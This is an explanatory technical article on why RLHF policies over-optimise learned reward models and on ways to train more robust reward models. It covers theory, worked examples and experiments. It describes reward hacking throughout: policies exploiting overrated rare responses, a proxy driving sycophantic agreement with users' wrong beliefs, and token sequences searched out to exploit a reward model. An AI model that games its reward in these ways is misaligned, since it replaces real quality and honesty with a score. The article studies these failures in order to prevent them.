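# Training Reward Models That Resist Over-Optimisation

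## How a reward model is trained and then over-optimised

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce responses people prefer. People compare pairs of responses, and a reward model, usually a language model with an altered last layer, learns to predict their choices. The reward model gives any prompt and response a numerical score, and the language model, known as the policy, is then trained to earn higher scores. The reward model stands in for people because they could not judge every response generated during training.

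The reward model's score is a proxy for quality. It tracks human judgement fairly well on responses like those in the comparisons and less well on other responses, which the policy produces more often as training continues. Quality and score rise together for a while, then quality falls while the score keeps rising. Researchers call this decline over-optimisation. It is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Over Optimization*, a chapter of Lambert's book on RLHF, distinguishes it from overfitting, which comes from training on too narrow a set of data, whereas over-optimisation comes from relying too heavily on an external signal.

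### From comparisons to a score

Training starts from the reference policy, a language model that developers have already fine-tuned on examples of good answers. For a prompt x, an annotator sees two responses and marks the better one. Liu, Shi and Sun's statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), gives an example from a public dataset. When asked who the president of South Africa is, one model answered Jacob Zuma, while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The annotator chose the second answer.

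To turn such choices into scores, developers assume the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y, and let the margin m be the preferred response's score minus the other's. The model gives the probability of the observed choice as

P = exp(r_preferred) / (exp(r_preferred) + exp(r_other)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−m)).

Maximising the likelihood of all the choices is the same as minimising the average of −log P, which is the Bradley–Terry loss, log(1 + exp(−m)). If a reward model gives both responses the same score, m = 0 and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. The loss is 0.13 if the preferred response scores 2 points higher than the other, and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower.

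This loss depends only on the differences between scores. As Liu and colleagues point out, adding the same constant to every score leaves the likelihood unchanged, so a score of 3 is meaningful only relative to another response's score. The loss also has no term for a response that appears in no comparison, so that response's score depends on how the network generalises from the responses that do appear.

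Building a reward model is relatively simple. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a typical method. It starts from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open 72-billion-parameter model, adds a linear layer after the last hidden layer to output one number, and minimises the loss over human preference pairs in batches of 256. One pass through the data gave better results than several. The labels are noisy. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar et al., 2023) puts typical agreement between human annotators at 60 to 75 per cent, so even a perfect reward model would often disagree with an individual label.

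### From a score to a policy

Once the reward model exists, developers look for a policy π that scores well without straying too far from the reference policy π_ref. The usual objective is to maximise, averaged over prompts,

E_π[r(x, y)] − (1/η) KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from the reference. The optimisation pressure is η, and a large η means that this movement is penalised only weakly. Many papers write the penalty coefficient 1/η as β, though some use β for η itself.

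This problem has an exact solution. For each prompt, define

π_η(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(η r(x, y)) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting this into the objective turns it, for a single prompt, into (1/η) log Z(x) − (1/η) KL(π ‖ π_η). The policy affects only the last term, and that term vanishes exactly when π = π_η. So the best policy is the reference policy with every response reweighted by the exponential of η times its score. A response with one extra point of reward gains a factor of e^η in relative probability, whether or not it deserves the point.

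Nobody can compute Z(x) for a language model, because it sums over every possible text. Practitioners approximate the solution with policy-gradient training, most often proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an update raises the probability of the responses that scored better than expected. PPO restricts how much each update can change the policy. To apply the KL penalty, practitioners subtract 1/η times a log ratio from each response's score, where the ratio is the response's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the initial one.

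Best-of-n sampling optimises against the proxy reward without changing any weights. The policy generates n responses to a prompt, and the system returns the one with the highest proxy score. The distance between the distribution of returned responses and the reference policy depends only on n: KL = log n − (n − 1)/n. Taking the best of 10 gives a distance of about 1.4 nats (the unit of KL with natural logarithms), and the best of 1,000 gives about 5.9. Each further nat requires nearly three times as many samples. Coste and colleagues went to n = 12,500, or roughly 8.4 nats, on 1,000 prompts, and generating and scoring the answers took around 700 GPU-hours.

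### A worked example with three responses

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, a, b and c, to which the reference policy gives probabilities 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01. Their true rewards are 0, 1 and −1. The proxy scores a and b correctly but gives c 3 instead of −1. This error is easy to make because only about 2 in 100 pairs sampled from the reference policy contain c, so the comparisons barely constrain c's score.

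At η = 2, response a keeps a weight of 0.50 × e⁰ = 0.50, response b gets 0.49 × e² ≈ 3.62, and response c gets 0.01 × e⁶ ≈ 4.03. Dividing each weight by the total of 8.15 gives the last row of the table.

| η | P(a) | P(b) | P(c) | Expected proxy reward | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.56 |
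| 2 | 0.06 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 1.93 | −0.05 |

Mild optimisation pressure raises true reward, because most of the probability that moves goes from a to b, and the proxy ranks that pair correctly. True reward peaks at about 0.58 near η = 0.75. The probability of c starts very low but grows relative to that of b by a factor of e² for each unit of η, and overtakes it just before η = 2. The proxy column rises throughout, so it gives no sign that true reward has started to fall.

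Under best-of-n sampling, expected true reward in this example also rises and then falls. The chance that none of n samples is c is 0.99ⁿ, and the chance that all of them are a is 0.5ⁿ, so expected true reward is 2 × 0.99ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ − 1. It peaks at 0.87 when n = 5 and is below zero by n = 70. The peak is higher than under exponential reweighting because best-of-n uses only the order of the scores. Scoring c at 1.1 would do as much harm as scoring it at 3, whereas under reweighting c's weight grows exponentially with the size of the overestimate.

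### The gold-reward-model experiment of 2022

By 2022 several groups had run into over-optimisation, but measuring it carefully would have required a great many human labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), then at OpenAI, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. They called it the gold reward model and treated its scores as the ground truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher, and they used 90 per cent of those labels to train smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and tracked the policy's gold score as they did so.

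Single prompts were erratic. For the riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water, the best of 10 samples from one run was a sponge, with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a passage about a tornado, which the proxy rated far higher and the gold model scored at −0.34. Averaged over many prompts, though, the curves were smooth. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

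R = d (α − β d) for best-of-n, and R = d (α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β are fitted constants (this β has nothing to do with the KL penalty). Setting the slope of the best-of-n curve to zero puts its peak at d = α/2β, with a gold score of α²/4β. The team chose that curve from runs with n up to 1,000 and then tested it at n = 60,000, where it held up. The reinforcement-learning curve is less tidy: it has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it cannot be right near the start.

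If the proxy equalled the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting on the proxy would raise the gold reward by a fixed fraction of the apparent gain, equal to the gold variance divided by the total variance. The gold reward would lag behind the proxy but never start to fall. It did fall, which Gao and colleagues attribute mostly to the policy moving outside the distribution on which the proxy was trained. They link that failure to the constant β and plain noise to the constant α.

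Larger reward models did better. In reinforcement learning, the improvement came entirely from changes in β, since one value of α fitted every size. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons; with fewer, reward models of every size stayed close to chance. Repeated training on the same comparisons was no substitute for new ones. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons left the validation loss at 0.684, barely below the log 2 (about 0.693) expected from random guessing, while a single pass over 8,000 reduced it to 0.655. A larger policy, with 6 billion parameters, gained less from optimisation than the smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

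Coste and colleagues later reproduced the pattern qualitatively with open models. The design measures how far a proxy is from the labels. Its inventors acknowledged that it doesn't measure how well the labels reflect what people actually want.

The 2022 team could not find a clean law for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. In a simplified model where responses have independent, normally distributed gold rewards, they prove that no policy can gain more than a constant times √min(K, log M), where K is the KL budget and M is the number of comparisons. Their experiment used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, √log M explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in peak gold reward, against 57 per cent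 for a straight line in M. Log M explained 99.0 per cent, and the data distinguished it from √log M only for the larger proxies. Both grow slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by about 40 per cent. Collecting more labels of the same kind is therefore an expensive way to raise the peak, which is a good reason to look at how the reward model uses the labels it has.

### Learned reward models in 2026

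Much reinforcement learning on language models no longer uses a learned score. When a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding, developers use verifiable rewards, which depend on whether the final answer matches or the tests pass. For open-ended tasks, many use rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria that a language model checks one by one and combines into a score. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) describes a trade-off between preference-based reward models, which apply almost anywhere but are opaque, and verifiable rewards, which are reliable but need an outcome that a machine can check.

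Current recipes combine several kinds of reward. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe published in September, uses answer-matching for mathematics, unit tests for code and rubrics for following instructions, and adds an RLHF stage with a learned Bradley–Terry reward model. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reserves learned preferences for tasks without a checkable answer, where a generative reward model compares each response with a fixed reference. The *GLM-5* technical report (2026) describes a general training stage that combines rules, generative judges and outcome reward models. The model's developers keep the outcome reward models because they are efficient and have low variance, but concede that these models are more open to exploitation.

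Verifiers and rubrics, the alternatives to a learned reward model, are also proxies. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, note that a verifier that checks only the final answer also rewards lucky guesses with invented reasoning. Rubrics leave things out. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), judges given the rubric preferred the trained model, but judges without it preferred the model from before training, even when the training used a stronger verifier. A developer can read a rubric and add the missing criterion, but a learned reward model has to be fixed through its training.

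### Repairing the score or restraining the policy

Developers can limit the policy, with a lower η, a smaller n or an earlier stop, or they can change the reward model so that the same optimisation pressure does less damage. In the three-response example, the best true reward that any choice of η can achieve with the faulty proxy is 0.58. If the score of c is corrected to −1, η = 2 yields 0.88. Correcting half the error helps almost as much. If training lowered the score of c only from 3 to 1, level with b and still two points too high, η = 2 would yield 0.85.

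The 2022 experiment supports this. Varying the KL penalty changed how far the policy moved from its starting point, but the gold score at any given distance stayed the same, so the penalty worked like stopping early. Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their hyperparameters. A larger reward model, by contrast, changed the curve of gold score against distance. Limiting the policy also requires knowing where the gold score peaks, which nobody can observe directly without a gold model. Some developers have dropped the KL penalty where they trust the reward. *GLM-5* and *Rufus-Air* both omit it in reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks.

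The methods that follow all act on the reward model. They change its loss, how several models are combined into one score, or the comparisons it learns from, including new ones collected between rounds of policy training. Most still assume a KL penalty, and any accompanying regret bounds usually take η as given.

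## Why an accurate reward model can still produce a bad policy

Developers test a reward model on comparisons held back from training. A low loss on this test is only weak evidence that the model is accurate on the less familiar responses that policy training comes to favour. Methods for training reward models have to deal with this gap, and several theorems now describe how large it can be.

### Low test error, large regret

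In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) use the term error-regret mismatch for a reward model that has low error on its data but whose optimal policy has large regret. They asked which data distributions rule this out. Their setting is a Markov decision process, in which a policy takes actions in a series of states and earns a reward for each. For a chatbot, the state is a prompt and the action is a response. Error is the average absolute difference between learned and true reward over the data distribution, divided by the range of the true reward. Regret excludes any KL penalty and ranges from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst. A data distribution is safe, for an error level ε and a regret level L, if every reward model with error at most ε leads to a policy with regret below L.

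The first result is reassuring. If the data give every state and action positive probability, then for any L above zero, a small enough ε makes the data safe. As the error approaches zero, the learned reward must approach the true reward everywhere, and eventually the same policies are optimal for both.

The required error can be tiny, however. In a summary of the paper, Lukas Fluri gives a sufficient condition:

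ε < (1 − γ)/√2 × (range of returns / range of rewards) × (smallest probability in the data) × L,

where γ is the discount factor for future rewards and a return is a policy's expected discounted total. The condition is tight up to a factor of √2. With one prompt and no later steps, everything before the smallest probability reduces to 1/√2.

In the earlier three-response example, the rarest response, c, has probability 0.01 under the reference policy. Even to rule out only the worst possible policy (L = 1), the condition requires an average error below about 0.7 per cent of the reward range. The faulty proxy overrates c by 4 points on a range of 2, but c appears only once in a hundred samples, so the average error is 2 per cent. The mistake adds about 0.03 to the average Bradley–Terry loss on pairs from the reference policy. But a policy trained on this proxy without a KL penalty would always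 answer c, which has the maximum regret of 1. A language model has an enormous number of possible responses, nearly all of them far rarer than one in a hundred, and the allowed error shrinks in proportion to the probability of the rarest response.

The second result fixes ε in advance. If some policy has regret of at least L, and the state-action pairs it visits have a total probability below ε in the data, then the data are unsafe. A reward model can give those pairs the maximum reward and match the true reward everywhere else. The bad policy then earns the maximum at every step, so it is optimal for the learned reward. The error on each of those pairs is at most the full reward range, and the pairs make up less than ε of the data, so the average error stays below ε.

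Fluri gives the example of a chatbot that should refuse dangerous requests. Harmful answers can be written in many styles, such as in different languages or with a cat emoji in place of every space, and at least one style will be very rare in the training data. A reward model could overrate that style with almost no effect on its test error. More generally, no data distribution is safe if there are at least 1/ε bad policies that visit entirely separate state-action pairs (for example, a hundred harmful styles when ε = 0.01). The probabilities of the policies' state-action pairs can't add up to more than one, so at least one policy's pairs must have a total probability of ε or less.

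Penalising the policy for moving away from the reference policy does not remove the problem. For penalised training, Fluri and colleagues prove the weaker guarantee that a reward model with sufficiently low error yields a policy with less regret than the reference policy. They also prove that in standard RLHF, which uses the Bradley–Terry loss and a KL penalty, comparisons sampled from the reference policy are unsafe whenever every prompt has a low-reward response that the reference policy produces rarely enough.

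The score a response needs to overcome the KL penalty grows only with the logarithm of its rarity, so an overestimated rare response can overcome the penalty while adding little to the reward model's average error. At η = 2, response c needs a score of about 3.0 to receive half the probability. If c were a one-in-a-million response, it would need about 7.6. The required overestimate would roughly double, from 4.0 to 8.6 points, while its contribution to the average error would fall more than four-thousandfold.

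These results cover the worst case: a data distribution counts as unsafe if even one bad reward model falls within the error limit, however unlikely training is to produce it. Fluri accepts that deep learning usually does better than this. He calls the results weak evidence that current techniques are not ready for high-stakes use, and leaves open how many of the failures seen in practice they explain. A network that has learned to penalise harmful answers in English and French may well do the same in German, but a low test error doesn't guarantee it. Any further protection has to come from how the network generalises, from the training method, or from data that contain the responses in question.

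### An exact formula for regret under a KL penalty

With a KL penalty, regret has a simple exact form. Write h for the true reward and r for the learned one, and let π_h and π_r be the policies that are optimal for each at the same optimisation pressure. The quantity of interest is the penalised true reward,

J(π) = E_π[h] − (1/η) KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The substitution that solved the policy's training objective works here too, with h in place of r. For a single prompt it gives

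J(π) = (1/η) log Z_h − (1/η) KL(π ‖ π_h),

where Z_h is the constant that normalises π_h. At π = π_h the last term vanishes. Subtracting J(π_r) from J(π_h) leaves

regret = J(π_h) − J(π_r) = (1/η) KL(π_r ‖ π_h).

In the three-response example at η = 2, π_r gives the responses a, b and c probabilities of 0.06, 0.44 and 0.49, while π_h gives them 0.12, 0.88 and 0.0003. The divergence between the two policies is 3.28, so the regret is 1.64. Of this, 0.93 is lost true reward. The other 0.71 is extra KL penalty, because π_r is further from the reference than π_h is.

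The order of the two policies in the divergence matters because the average is over responses that the trained policy produces, which include many overrated responses and few underrated ones. Suppose instead that the proxy underrated c, scoring it at −1 when it was truly worth 3. The error would still be 4 points, but the regret would fall to 0.34, because the policy would only miss a good response that it rarely produced anyway. This asymmetry is an argument for pessimism, the practice of scoring a response low when its quality is uncertain.

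Developers cannot train a reward model by minimising this regret directly, because it depends on the unknown h and is not a convex function of the scores. They need to relate regret to an error they can measure on labelled data.

### The coverage bound

Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, provide such a link. Let ρ be the distribution that supplies the labelled responses, and consider the blended rewards r_t = (1 − t)r + t h, which run from the learned reward at t = 0 to the true one at t = 1. Each blend has its own optimal policy, π_t. Their theorem states that

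regret ≤ (η/2) × (largest value of π_t(y)/ρ(y) over all t and y) × Var_ρ(h − r).

The density ratio in the middle measures coverage. It is large when some policy on the path often produces a response that is rare in the data. The last factor is the variance of the reward error on the data. Like the Bradley–Terry loss, this variance doesn't change when a constant is added to every score.

The proof starts from the regret identity. Differentiating log Z twice along the path yields an exact expression,

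regret = η ∫₀¹ (1 − t) Var_{π_t}(h − r) dt,

so regret depends on the variance of the error under the policies between π_r and π_h. Nobody has labelled data from those policies. But no response is more than the largest density ratio times as likely under π_t as under ρ, so the variance under π_t is at most that ratio times the variance under ρ. The integral of (1 − t) contributes the factor of one half.

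In the three-response example, suppose the reference policy supplies the data. The error is −4 on c and zero elsewhere, so its variance is 16 × 0.01 × 0.99 ≈ 0.158. The density ratio is largest for c at t = 0, where the trained policy produces c about 49 times as often as the reference policy does. At η = 2 the bound is 49.5 × 0.158 ≈ 7.8, nearly five times the true regret of 1.64. The bound is loose because it applies the largest ratio to the whole path, even though the probability of c falls below 2 per cent by the halfway point.

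Both factors shrink as the reward model improves. The table shows the effect of lowering c's score in steps, still at η = 2 and with data from the reference policy.

| Score of c (true value −1) | Variance of the error | Largest density ratio | Bound | Actual regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.158 | 49.5 | 7.8 | 1.64 |
| 2 | 0.089 | 11.7 | 1.0 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0.040 | 1.8 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

Halving the error divides its variance by 4 and the density ratio by nearly 28. Regret falls by a factor of about 60 because the policy produces the response much less often. This is why correcting only half of the error recovered nearly all the true reward in the earlier example.

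If the labelled responses came from the faulty policy π_r, the largest density ratio would drop to about 2, but the variance would rise to 4.0 because c would make up half the data. The bound for the existing reward model would hardly change, at 7.9. However, the model's error would now be obvious. As retraining lowered c's score, the ratio would stay near 2, so a low error on those data would guarantee low regret. Dandapanthula and colleagues use this reasoning to choose which responses to label, in a method they call envelope sampling.

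They also built an example they could compute exactly. A language model answers trivia questions after the user has stated a wrong belief, and it can give only the correct answer or the user's. Before optimisation, it answers wrongly 3.1 per cent of the time. The proxy is a language model prompted to reward agreement with the user. Optimising exactly against this proxy at η = 4 raises the error rate to 37.7 per cent, even though the answers it overrates made up only about 3 per cent of the original model's output.

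The bound has practical limits. It assumes that policy training reaches the exact optimum for r, which the team lists as an idealisation. The density ratio depends on h, so nobody can calculate it for a real task without a further assumption about the true reward. The ratio can also be very large. With data from the reference policy, it can reach e raised to η times the score range. If a reward model's scores span 10 points and η = 2, the ratio could be as high as e²⁰, or nearly 500 million.

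### Errors among the highest scores

The exponential weighting suggests that mistakes about highly scored responses should matter most. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, work this out under two assumptions. Under the reference policy, the true reward is evenly spread between 0 and 1, like a percentile rank, and the proxy's errors shuffle the scores without changing their overall distribution. The KL divergence of the trained policy then depends only on η, and its expected true reward is

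η/(e^η − 1) × ∫₀¹ q(u) e^{ηu} du,

where q(u) is the true reward of responses with proxy score u.

At η = 10 the divergence is 1.3 nats, close to that of best-of-10 sampling. The policy then puts 63 per cent of its probability on the tenth of responses with the highest proxy scores and less than 0.01 per cent on the lowest tenth. With a perfect proxy, expected true reward rises from 0.50 to 0.90. Reversing the order within the lowest tenth makes no visible difference, and reversing it within the top tenth lowers expected true reward only to 0.89. If the proxy instead moves the worst tenth of responses to the top and keeps the rest in order, expected true reward falls from its starting value of 0.50 to 0.37.

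Zhang and colleagues conclude that over-optimisation comes mainly from inaccuracy in the high-reward region. They calculate that a proxy that ranks only the best 10 per cent of responses correctly comes close to the optimum at moderate KL, even if it misgrades all the others. The figures above qualify this conclusion. Confusing excellent responses with very good ones does little harm, but ranking bad responses among them does much more, so keeping bad responses out of the top ranks is the more urgent task for a reward model.

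Their experiments used rubrics instead of a learned score. GPT-4.1 wrote a rubric for each prompt and refined it by comparing pairs of answers from either a good model or a great one. GPT-4.1 also served as the judge, so any disagreement between a rubric and its judgments counts as proxy error. The team measured how often each rubric agreed with the judge on pairs from a stronger model and on pairs from a weaker one, counting ties as wrong. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter policy on medical prompts and compared its answers with those of a stronger version of the same model.

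| Pairs used to refine the rubric | Agreement on stronger pairs | Agreement on weaker pairs | Policy's win rate, health |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3% | 66.2% | 21.7% |
| One good pair | 42.2% | 67.9% | 22.4% |
| One great pair | 45.8% | 66.7% | 26.5% |
| Four great pairs | 49.2% | 68.9% | 31.4% |
| Four great and diverse pairs | 47.9% | 69.8% | 34.4% |

In the second and third rows, one great pair helped more than one good pair on the stronger answers and less on the weaker ones, and it produced the better policy. In longer runs, policies trained on the initial rubrics peaked early and then declined, while those trained on the most refined rubrics did not decline until late in training. Accuracy on the stronger answers does not fully explain policy quality, though, since the last row has the best policy but not the best agreement on stronger pairs.

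It isn't clear how far this applies to learned reward models. When the same team added 5,000 responses from other models to the training data of a Bradley–Terry reward model, the policy did not benefit. They note that others have succeeded with far more of this kind of data, up to 20 million samples. The reference policy rarely produces high-quality responses, so examples usually have to come from other sources, and a reward model trained on them may learn superficial features that identify their source.

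### When a few errors are enormous

The percentile assumption limits how large a score can be. Real reward models have no such limit unless their developers impose one, so a very few responses may score far above all the others. It therefore matters whether the scores have light or heavy tails. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) consider scores whose chance of exceeding t falls roughly like exp(−t^θ). A normal distribution has θ = 2, an exponential one has θ = 1, and tails with θ below 1 are heavy.

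With heavy tails, according to a result credited to Kwa and colleagues (2024), the average proxy reward can grow without limit while the KL divergence stays below any budget, however small. The policy can achieve this by choosing higher-scoring responses less often. Suppose it behaves like the reference except that, with probability p, it picks a response scoring above t. Its KL divergence is then at most about p t^θ, while its average score rises by about p t. If the budget is ε, p can be as large as ε/t^θ, which makes the gain ε t^(1−θ). With θ = 1, the gain is ε whatever t is. With θ = ½ and a budget of 0.1, the gain is about 1 at t = 100, 10 at t = 10,000 and 100 at t = 1,000,000.

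In this construction p shrinks towards zero, so the policy behaves almost exactly like the reference. If the extreme scores are errors, the proxy reward rises without real improvement, but this may do little harm. Further training does harm when it makes the overrated responses common.

Zhang, Li and colleagues produced that outcome deliberately. They trained a policy with 1.5 billion parameters on a small reward model and tracked its quality with a stronger one. Before training, they raised the absolute value of each of the small model's scores to a power κ (1, 6, 8 or 10) and kept the sign. This preserves the order of the scores, so the reward model's accuracy on any set of comparisons doesn't change. At κ = 8, a score with normal tails becomes heavy-tailed, with θ = ¼. With a KL penalty and the larger powers, the policy's score from the stronger model rose and then collapsed. When the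 team replaced KL with Rényi divergences, which penalise large probability ratios more severely, that score mostly rose and levelled off.

That remedy acts on the policy, but the experiment is also relevant to reward-model training. A reward model that gets every comparison right can still produce a bad policy if the gaps between its scores are badly out of proportion. Best-of-n sampling avoids this problem because it uses only the order of the scores.

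It is less certain how often reward models have heavy tails in ordinary use. The same researchers acknowledge that common open reward models look approximately light-tailed on familiar prompts. In a second experiment, they let a policy search for token sequences that exploit an 8-billion-parameter reward model, which received the response without its prompt. Heavier tails then appeared without any transformation. Under the KL penalty, the targeted model's score kept rising while a different reward model's score rose and then fell. The tails therefore depend on which responses the policy explores, so a light tail on test prompts provides only limited reassurance. A language model with a length limit has finitely many responses, so its scores have a maximum and the gain cannot be infinite, but it can still be very large.

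### Accuracy and the speed of training

The regret results with a KL penalty describe the policy that is optimal for the learned reward, not how long training takes to reach it. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies that training time. It focuses on reward variance, the variance of the reward model's scores over responses that the current policy produces for a prompt. Reward variance is high when the reward model clearly separates likely responses, and low when it gives them all nearly the same score. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, so a reward model can have high or low reward variance whatever its accuracy.

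The time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount provably grows at least as fast as the average initial reward variance to the power −⅓, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises this lower limit tenfold. This holds for both the true reward and the proxy. Language models use the softmax function to turn internal scores into probabilities, which makes the gradient nearly vanish when reward variance is low. The higher derivatives are also small, so the gradient can't grow quickly. The proof assumes exact gradients and very small steps.

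A second theorem compares two reward models used to train a simplified policy with a separate parameter for every response. The first model ranks every pair of responses correctly but gives the likely responses nearly equal scores, so training can take arbitrarily long. The second gets almost every pair wrong but gives one good response a very high score, so training is fast if the policy already produces that response reasonably often.

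Razin and colleagues trained a policy with 2.8 billion parameters on several proxies scaled to a common range, using a large reward model as the true reward. They made one proxy by narrowing the gaps between the true scores without changing their order, so it was 100 per cent accurate but had a reward variance of only 0.11. Five ordinary learned proxies had variances of 0.31 to 0.63 but were only 59 to 66 per cent accurate on the policy's own responses. The perfectly accurate proxy raised true reward much more slowly than the less accurate ones. For the first couple of epochs, training on one learned proxy even raised true reward more than training on the true reward itself, which had a variance of 0.26.

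Across this handful of reward models, the correlation between reward variance and the gain in true reward after one epoch was 0.83. The correlation for accuracy on the policy's own responses was −0.28, partly because the artificial proxy was included. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. Accuracy mattered more as training continued. With the learned proxies, true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell, and the more accurate models usually reached a given true reward at a smaller KL divergence. In a separate test of public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest gains in proxy reward, but it was inaccurate and did not produce matching gains in true reward.

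Reward variance also depends on the policy, so a reward model that trains one language model quickly may train another slowly. This problem does not arise in best-of-n sampling, where a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

Methods meant to make a reward model more robust, such as penalising large scores or marking down uncertain responses, can also narrow the score gaps between the responses that a policy is likely to produce. The developer can adjust η to compensate if every score is multiplied by the same factor, but not if the differences among ordinary responses shrink while a few unusual responses keep theirs. A robust method therefore has to hold down the scores of responses that the data barely cover while still separating good responses from mediocre ones among those that the policy already produces.

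## Regularised losses on a fixed set of comparisons

The least disruptive way to change a reward model is to modify the Bradley–Terry loss and leave the comparisons, the network and the policy training unchanged. Batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation penalises outlying scores, iterative data smoothing softens the labels as training proceeds, and InfoRM limits how much information about a response can affect its score. These methods address two weaknesses of the loss.

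### Free constants and endless margins

Because the loss depends only on score differences, a reward model can score the answers to one prompt around 20 and the answers to another around −5 without increasing the loss. This doesn't harm an exactly optimal policy, but it means the network can produce large scores that carry no information about preference.

The second weakness, that the loss can push margins up without limit, does more damage. In the Bradley–Terry model, the margin m between two responses determines the probability that one beats the other. If a response wins 73 per cent of its comparisons with another, the loss is lowest at a margin of log(0.73/0.27), or about 1. If it wins all of them, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows. This is always the case for a response compared once and preferred once. Gradient descent on that single margin, starting from zero, follows m +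 exp(m) = t + 1, where t is the number of steps times the step size. The margin grows slowly but without limit, reaching 2.2 at t = 10, 4.6 at t = 100 and 6.9 at t = 1,000.

*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) shows how this can mislead a policy. In its example, three responses have true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. The data compare the first with the second 1,000 times and the first with the third only once. The 1,000 comparisons put the reward gap between the first two responses at about 1, give or take 0.07. The third response has a 27 per cent chance of winning its only comparison. If it wins, full training puts its estimated reward infinitely far above the first's. A policy without a KL penalty then always chooses the third response and earns 0 instead of 1.

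Preference datasets often contain just one comparison per prompt. If every response had its own score, training on such a dataset would push every margin towards infinity. In a network, the scores depend on shared parameters, which limits the margins, and developers usually stop after a pass or two through the data. Zhu and colleagues explain why stopping early helps. If all scores start equal, then after one gradient step each score is proportional to the response's wins minus its losses. A response with one lucky win therefore scores far below one with 731 wins and 269 losses, by a ratio of 1 to 462. However, a single step can leave the scores far from their true values.

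### Penalising outlying scores

Batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation (BSR) comes from Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*. For a batch of B comparisons, their loss is

average of log(1 + exp(−m)) + λ × (average of all 2B scores in the batch)²,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Hong and colleagues explain over-optimisation through the network's last layer, which multiplies a weight vector by the hidden state, the list of numbers that the network computes for a response. The score is the product of the two vectors' lengths (norms) and the cosine of the angle between them. In their runs, the weight vector's norm stayed near 1 throughout training, while the distance between the hidden states of preferred and rejected responses kept growing and became very large for some pairs. They argue that this makes a reward model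 overconfident, since an unfamiliar response whose hidden state has a large norm can receive an extreme score. With BSR, the hidden-state norms varied less and stayed in a similar range on new prompts and responses.

The formula doesn't quite match this explanation. Scores of 10 and −10 average to zero, so the penalty on them is zero. Its gradient is the same for every response in the batch, so it shifts all the scores together and leaves the margins unchanged unless shared parameters alter them indirectly. The gradient printed in the paper is proportional to each response's own score, as it would be for a penalty on the average of the squared scores, which does restrain outliers. If each response's score could be adjusted independently, the squared penalty would give a response that won its only comparison a margin of 3.9 at λ = 0.01 and 5.8 at λ = 0.001, while under the printed penalty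 the margin would still grow without limit.

Hong and colleagues first tested BSR with a gold reward model, which labelled one pair of responses for each of 51,200 prompts. They trained reward models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and checked their rankings on new prompts, on responses from language models absent from the training data, and on both together. Reward models trained with BSR agreed best with the gold model overall, although the gains for the smallest models were slight. A loss that pushed preferred and rejected scores even further apart did worse than plain Bradley–Terry, as the explanation predicts. A loss that divided each margin by the size of the two scores also did worse, so the size of a score seems to carry some useful information.

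They then trained 8-billion-parameter reward models on a public set of 80,000 comparisons and tested them on RM-Bench, a benchmark that groups pairs of responses by difficulty. The two responses in a hard pair differ only subtly.

| λ | Hard pairs | Normal pairs | Easy pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.8% | 74.0% | 88.4% | 70.1% |
| 0.0001 | 47.9% | 74.3% | 87.4% | 69.9% |
| 0.001 | 52.1% | 73.5% | 85.0% | 70.2% |
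| 0.01 | 55.7% | 72.5% | 81.9% | 70.0% |

The penalty raises accuracy on hard pairs by 7.9 points but lowers it on easy pairs by 6.5, and overall accuracy hardly changes. The trade may still be worthwhile. Without the penalty, the reward model does worse than chance on hard pairs, which suggests that it relies on a misleading cue. Hong and colleagues also cite the benchmark's creators, who found that the quality of the resulting policy correlates best with accuracy on hard pairs and almost not at all with accuracy on easy pairs.

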